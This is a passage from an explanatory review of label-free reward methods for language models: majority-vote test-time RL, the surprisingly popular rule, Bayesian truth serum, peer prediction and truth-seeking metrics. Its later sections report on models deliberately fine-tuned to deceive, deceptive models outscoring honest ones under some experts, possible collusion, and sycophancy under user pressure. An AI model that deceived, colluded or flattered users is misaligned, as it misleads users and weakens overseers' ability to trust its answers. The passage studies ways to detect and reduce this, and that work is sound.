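*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a more general explanation. Each training step updates the model's shared parameters using a whole batch of questions, and a question's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If wrong votes on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the useful pushes add up. In the first batch for one 4-billion-parameter model, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

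A correct answer that loses the vote can become more common even though it earns no reward, because training on other questions improves the reasoning that leads to it. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which the model did not train on, the model's vote got 66 wrong before training. After 20 training steps, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce. On all of MATH-500, training with votes raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training with an answer key raised it to 84.5%.

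### When the errors are shared

Wrong labels stop cancelling out when they follow a common pattern. Wilson and colleagues reversed some correct rewards and measured how closely the resulting update matched the one from the original rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% at random left the similarity at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones lowered it to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly the wrong way. They expect majority rewards to fail for the same reason on questions with widely held misconceptions, where a correct answer is likely to be in the minority.

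Long training can also make a model's answers more consistent but less accurate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 training steps that rewarded it for matching its own majority answer on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. Because all its samples agreed, they all earned full reward, and GRPO had no signal to correct the habit.

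This is an extreme case, but *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority rewards in all the settings it compares. *From the Inside Out* (2026) disputes the favourable interpretation of lucky hits. In its experiments, agreement among samples rose much faster with rewards based on majority answers than with rewards based on true answers, which it attributes to voting making models converge too quickly.

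*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to catch the problem early by tracking how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, then intervening on questions that look at risk. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can overturn a popular mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong majorities caused by unlucky sampling from those where the model really does favour the wrong answer. Developers can reduce the first kind by treating close votes more cautiously. But a 90% majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong, and the paper concludes that the second kind is generally impossible to identify without outside information.

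Polling several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on one set of results and 60% on another, and more accurate models tended to agree more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

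On some tasks, models' errors differ enough for a vote to work well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to choose among 12 solutions from one strong model. This performed best among methods that don't use an answer key on every benchmark that was not already nearly solved. The paper attributes the result to the models' errors being less correlated.

### The surprisingly popular answer

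Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to select an answer without an answer key, even when only a minority gives that answer. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then select the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In one simple model of this question, 67% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 95% would if it were. People know these figures but not which case is real. Someone who says yes is 67% sure, so they predict that 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or 86%, of people will say yes. Someone who says no is 83% sure, so they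 predict that 71% will say yes. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% say yes. "No" is chosen as the answer because it is more popular than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model, both questions produce exactly the same votes and confidences.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
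| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because it would have to give the same answer to both. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because people expected most others to say yes about Philadelphia but not about Columbia.

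Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions that also asked for confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, and 22.2% fewer than picking the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference was not statistically significant. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split.

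The art prices show how a majority vote can suppress dissent. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

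In the running example, an outsider with 10% of the votes wins if people predicted less than 10% on average. The margin can be very narrow, and with 100 voters, luck alone typically moves a 10% share by about three points in either direction. If people habitually underestimate minority vote shares, and predict 5% for every outsider that gets 10%, the rule will pick the outsider every time and become recklessly contrarian without anyone intending it.

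### Paying for surprise

The surprisingly popular rule chooses an answer for the group. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, turns the same idea into a score for each person:

score = ln(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) + prediction score.

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is a log score for predicting how the group will answer. In the Philadelphia example, the first part is +0.62 for those who say no and −0.19 for those who say yes.

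People don't know which answer will be surprisingly popular, so they have to weigh both cases. The table shows the average that each group can expect for the first part of the score in a large population where everyone else is honest.

| What the person believes | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital (67% sure) | **+0.01** | −0.55 |
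| Philadelphia is not the capital (83% sure) | −0.14 | **+0.32** |

Members of both groups can expect a higher score if they answer honestly, even though nobody checks the answer. This result assumes that the group is large and that its members agree on how votes would split in each case. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the true state of affairs is fixed, that different evidence leads to different predictions, and that everyone else answers honestly. Even then, the score rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may be false.

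Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as the reward in GRPO. The respondents are a group of samples from one model, and each gives a true-or-false answer and predicts how the group will answer. Training used no correct answers, yet the share of answers the model changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The result was about as good as GRPO with true labels.

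But Mytsyk and colleagues found that the honesty guarantee may not explain this success. Another scoring rule, which gives rare answers higher scores but doesn't use predictions, worked just as well, while a version of the truth serum designed for small groups did not reduce sycophancy. They suggest that the extra reward for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy. If so, a developer should check that the trained model still agrees with users who are right.

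When a model names the outsider in 10% of its samples, the reward depends on how accurately it predicts that share. If the samples predict 10%, the first part of the score is zero for both answers. If they predict 5%, the outsider earns +0.69 and the favourite −0.05. Neither result depends on which answer is correct, because the samples reflect only the model's existing beliefs.

### Language models as voters

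The assumption of independent evidence often fails for language models, because they learn from much of the same text. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule and four kinds of voting on five open models, using yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. With 125 votes per question, no method was consistently better than the others, and all did no better than chance on future events. The models predicted one another's answers much better than they identified correct ones.

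The models' answers were correlated even when there was no correct answer. When given a random string of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as evidence that an answer's surprising popularity can count against it. But the exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so reversing almost any model-based rule should do well. In an appendix, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also claim that the surprisingly popular rule produced large gains on this exam, but their results for individual models do not support this, since the rule was at most about five points better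 than majority voting.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but calibration error was 21 to 32% lower. A developer could therefore use the vote to pick the answer and the truth serum to decide how confident to be in it. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), an inverse version of the surprisingly popular rule usually beat both the original rule and majority voting.

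According to Mytsyk and colleagues, the earlier *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had a more encouraging result, finding that surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on TruthfulQA. However, any rule that penalises popular answers has an advantage on TruthfulQA.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer for the information it gives about other models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, called the expert, to measure this. The expert first estimates the probability of model B's answer to a question without seeing model A's. It then sees A's answer and estimates the probability again. A's reward is

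ln(probability of B's answer after seeing A's / probability of B's answer before).

If A's answer raises the expert's probability for B's answer from 10% to 30%, A earns ln 3, or about 1.10. If it lowers the probability, A loses points. Every model takes both roles, and its score combines the results over all its peers. This works even when the answers are long pieces of reasoning, which can't be matched to one another for a vote.

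Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by changing its strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The expected score for honest answers is the mutual information between two models' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other, and distorting an answer can only reduce it. A second theorem shows that the result holds approximately when beliefs differ, provided the pool of models and experts is large and representative. Neither theorem rules out models gaining by colluding.

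The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to score higher than those with 70 billion, which tended to beat those with 8 billion. Small experts were especially good at exposing deception. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it sees, and a misleading answer hurts its predictions more.

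The training experiment began by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter judge. The same training hardly changed a Llama model that had not been made deceptive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can restore honesty, but not that it can teach a model to find answers it did not already know.

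The scores are also a weak guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. When the scores were averaged by subject, their correlation with accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

### What a lone correct model earns

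In the running example, suppose each model names the outsider 10% of the time. When one model names it, any other model also names it 30% of the time. The expert knows these figures. The table shows what a model earns from one peer when its evidence favours the outsider.

| Model's answer | Peer names outsider | Peer names favourite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (honest) | +1.10 | −0.25 | **+0.15** |
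| Favourite (copying) | −0.25 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

The first row has the same numbers as the consensus-relative log score for a forecaster who reports 30%, but with the peer's answer in place of the truth. Dissent raises the score on average because other models sometimes find the same evidence. If only one model is right, it loses 0.25 per peer, when it would have gained 0.02 by agreeing with them. If its evidence never reaches other models, its honest answer doesn't help predict theirs, and a well-informed expert would give it zero.

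A lone model can do better if it explains why the others will go wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will make mistakes. A solution that describes the likely mistake could raise the expert's probability for the popular wrong answer, and so earn a positive score even if no peer agrees with it.

Qiu and colleagues tested one honest model alongside three deceptive ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher, and they also did so when the groups were evenly split. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the three-to-one results varied. But when the researchers changed one model's answer and kept the others fixed, honesty generally scored higher than deception, whatever the mix of honest and deceptive models. An honest model can therefore have a reason to stay honest even when it ranks below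 its deceptive peers. The deceptive models were following instructions to lie, so the tests don't show what happens when the other models sincerely share a misconception.

### Measuring truth-seeking

A developer can also reward how a model reasons. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI safety fellows program, defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own learned beliefs through reasoning. It identifies seven behaviours that interfere with this and tries to measure each.

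| Behaviour | Measure |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | Rating by an AI judge that uses debate |
| Trying too hard to be acceptable | Same judge |
| Parroting common wisdom | Same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether a model's starting belief predicts how its reasoning will change it |
| Hidden sycophancy in reasoning | Whether a user's unexplained support for a wrong answer makes the model less accurate |
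| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from answers to other questions |
| Claims too vague to test | How much a response helps another model predict outside information |

The first six measures showed some agreement with human judgments or known outcomes, and the seventh failed. On difficult conceptual questions, the AI judge's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings, but nobody knows whether the correlation would hold if a model were trained to maximize the judge's ratings. The consistency measure tracked ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the chatbot response they prefer. Those ratings are an awkward standard for truth-seeking, because users may vote against a correct answer they find implausible.

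The confirmation-bias measure is particularly useful for low-prior answers because it can detect reckless contrarianism without an answer key. A rational reasoner may change its mind on any question, but its starting belief should not predict its average change. Suppose a model starts by giving the low-prior answer 10% on each of 100 questions. If it ends at 30% on 25 of them and about 3% on the other 75, its average is still 10%, and it passes. If it ends at 5% on average, its reasoning is reinforcing what it already believed. If it ends at 30% on average, it is drifting toward low-prior answers. A model that moved up and down at random would also pass, so passing does not show that its changes were justified.

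Improving one behaviour rarely improved the others. When training used one measure and testing used another, about half the results showed no benefit or got worse. Only two cases showed clear transfer. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasting questions made forecasts more consistent. Across system prompts, accuracy in forecasting did not correlate with accuracy in reviewing academic papers.

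In one training method, researchers listed the considerations in a human-written answer and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. A model that covers six of ten considerations earns 0.6 whether it supports the likely answer or the unlikely one, and it isn't penalized for raising points the human missed. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that this method led to large improvements on other subjects and measures, which is in some tension with its general finding of limited transfer. The training seemed to make the model better at thinking of considerations, without clearly improving its judgment of them. Rewarding forecasts with the Brier score did improve judgment on forecasting questions, but training on considerations first and the Brier score second worked poorly.
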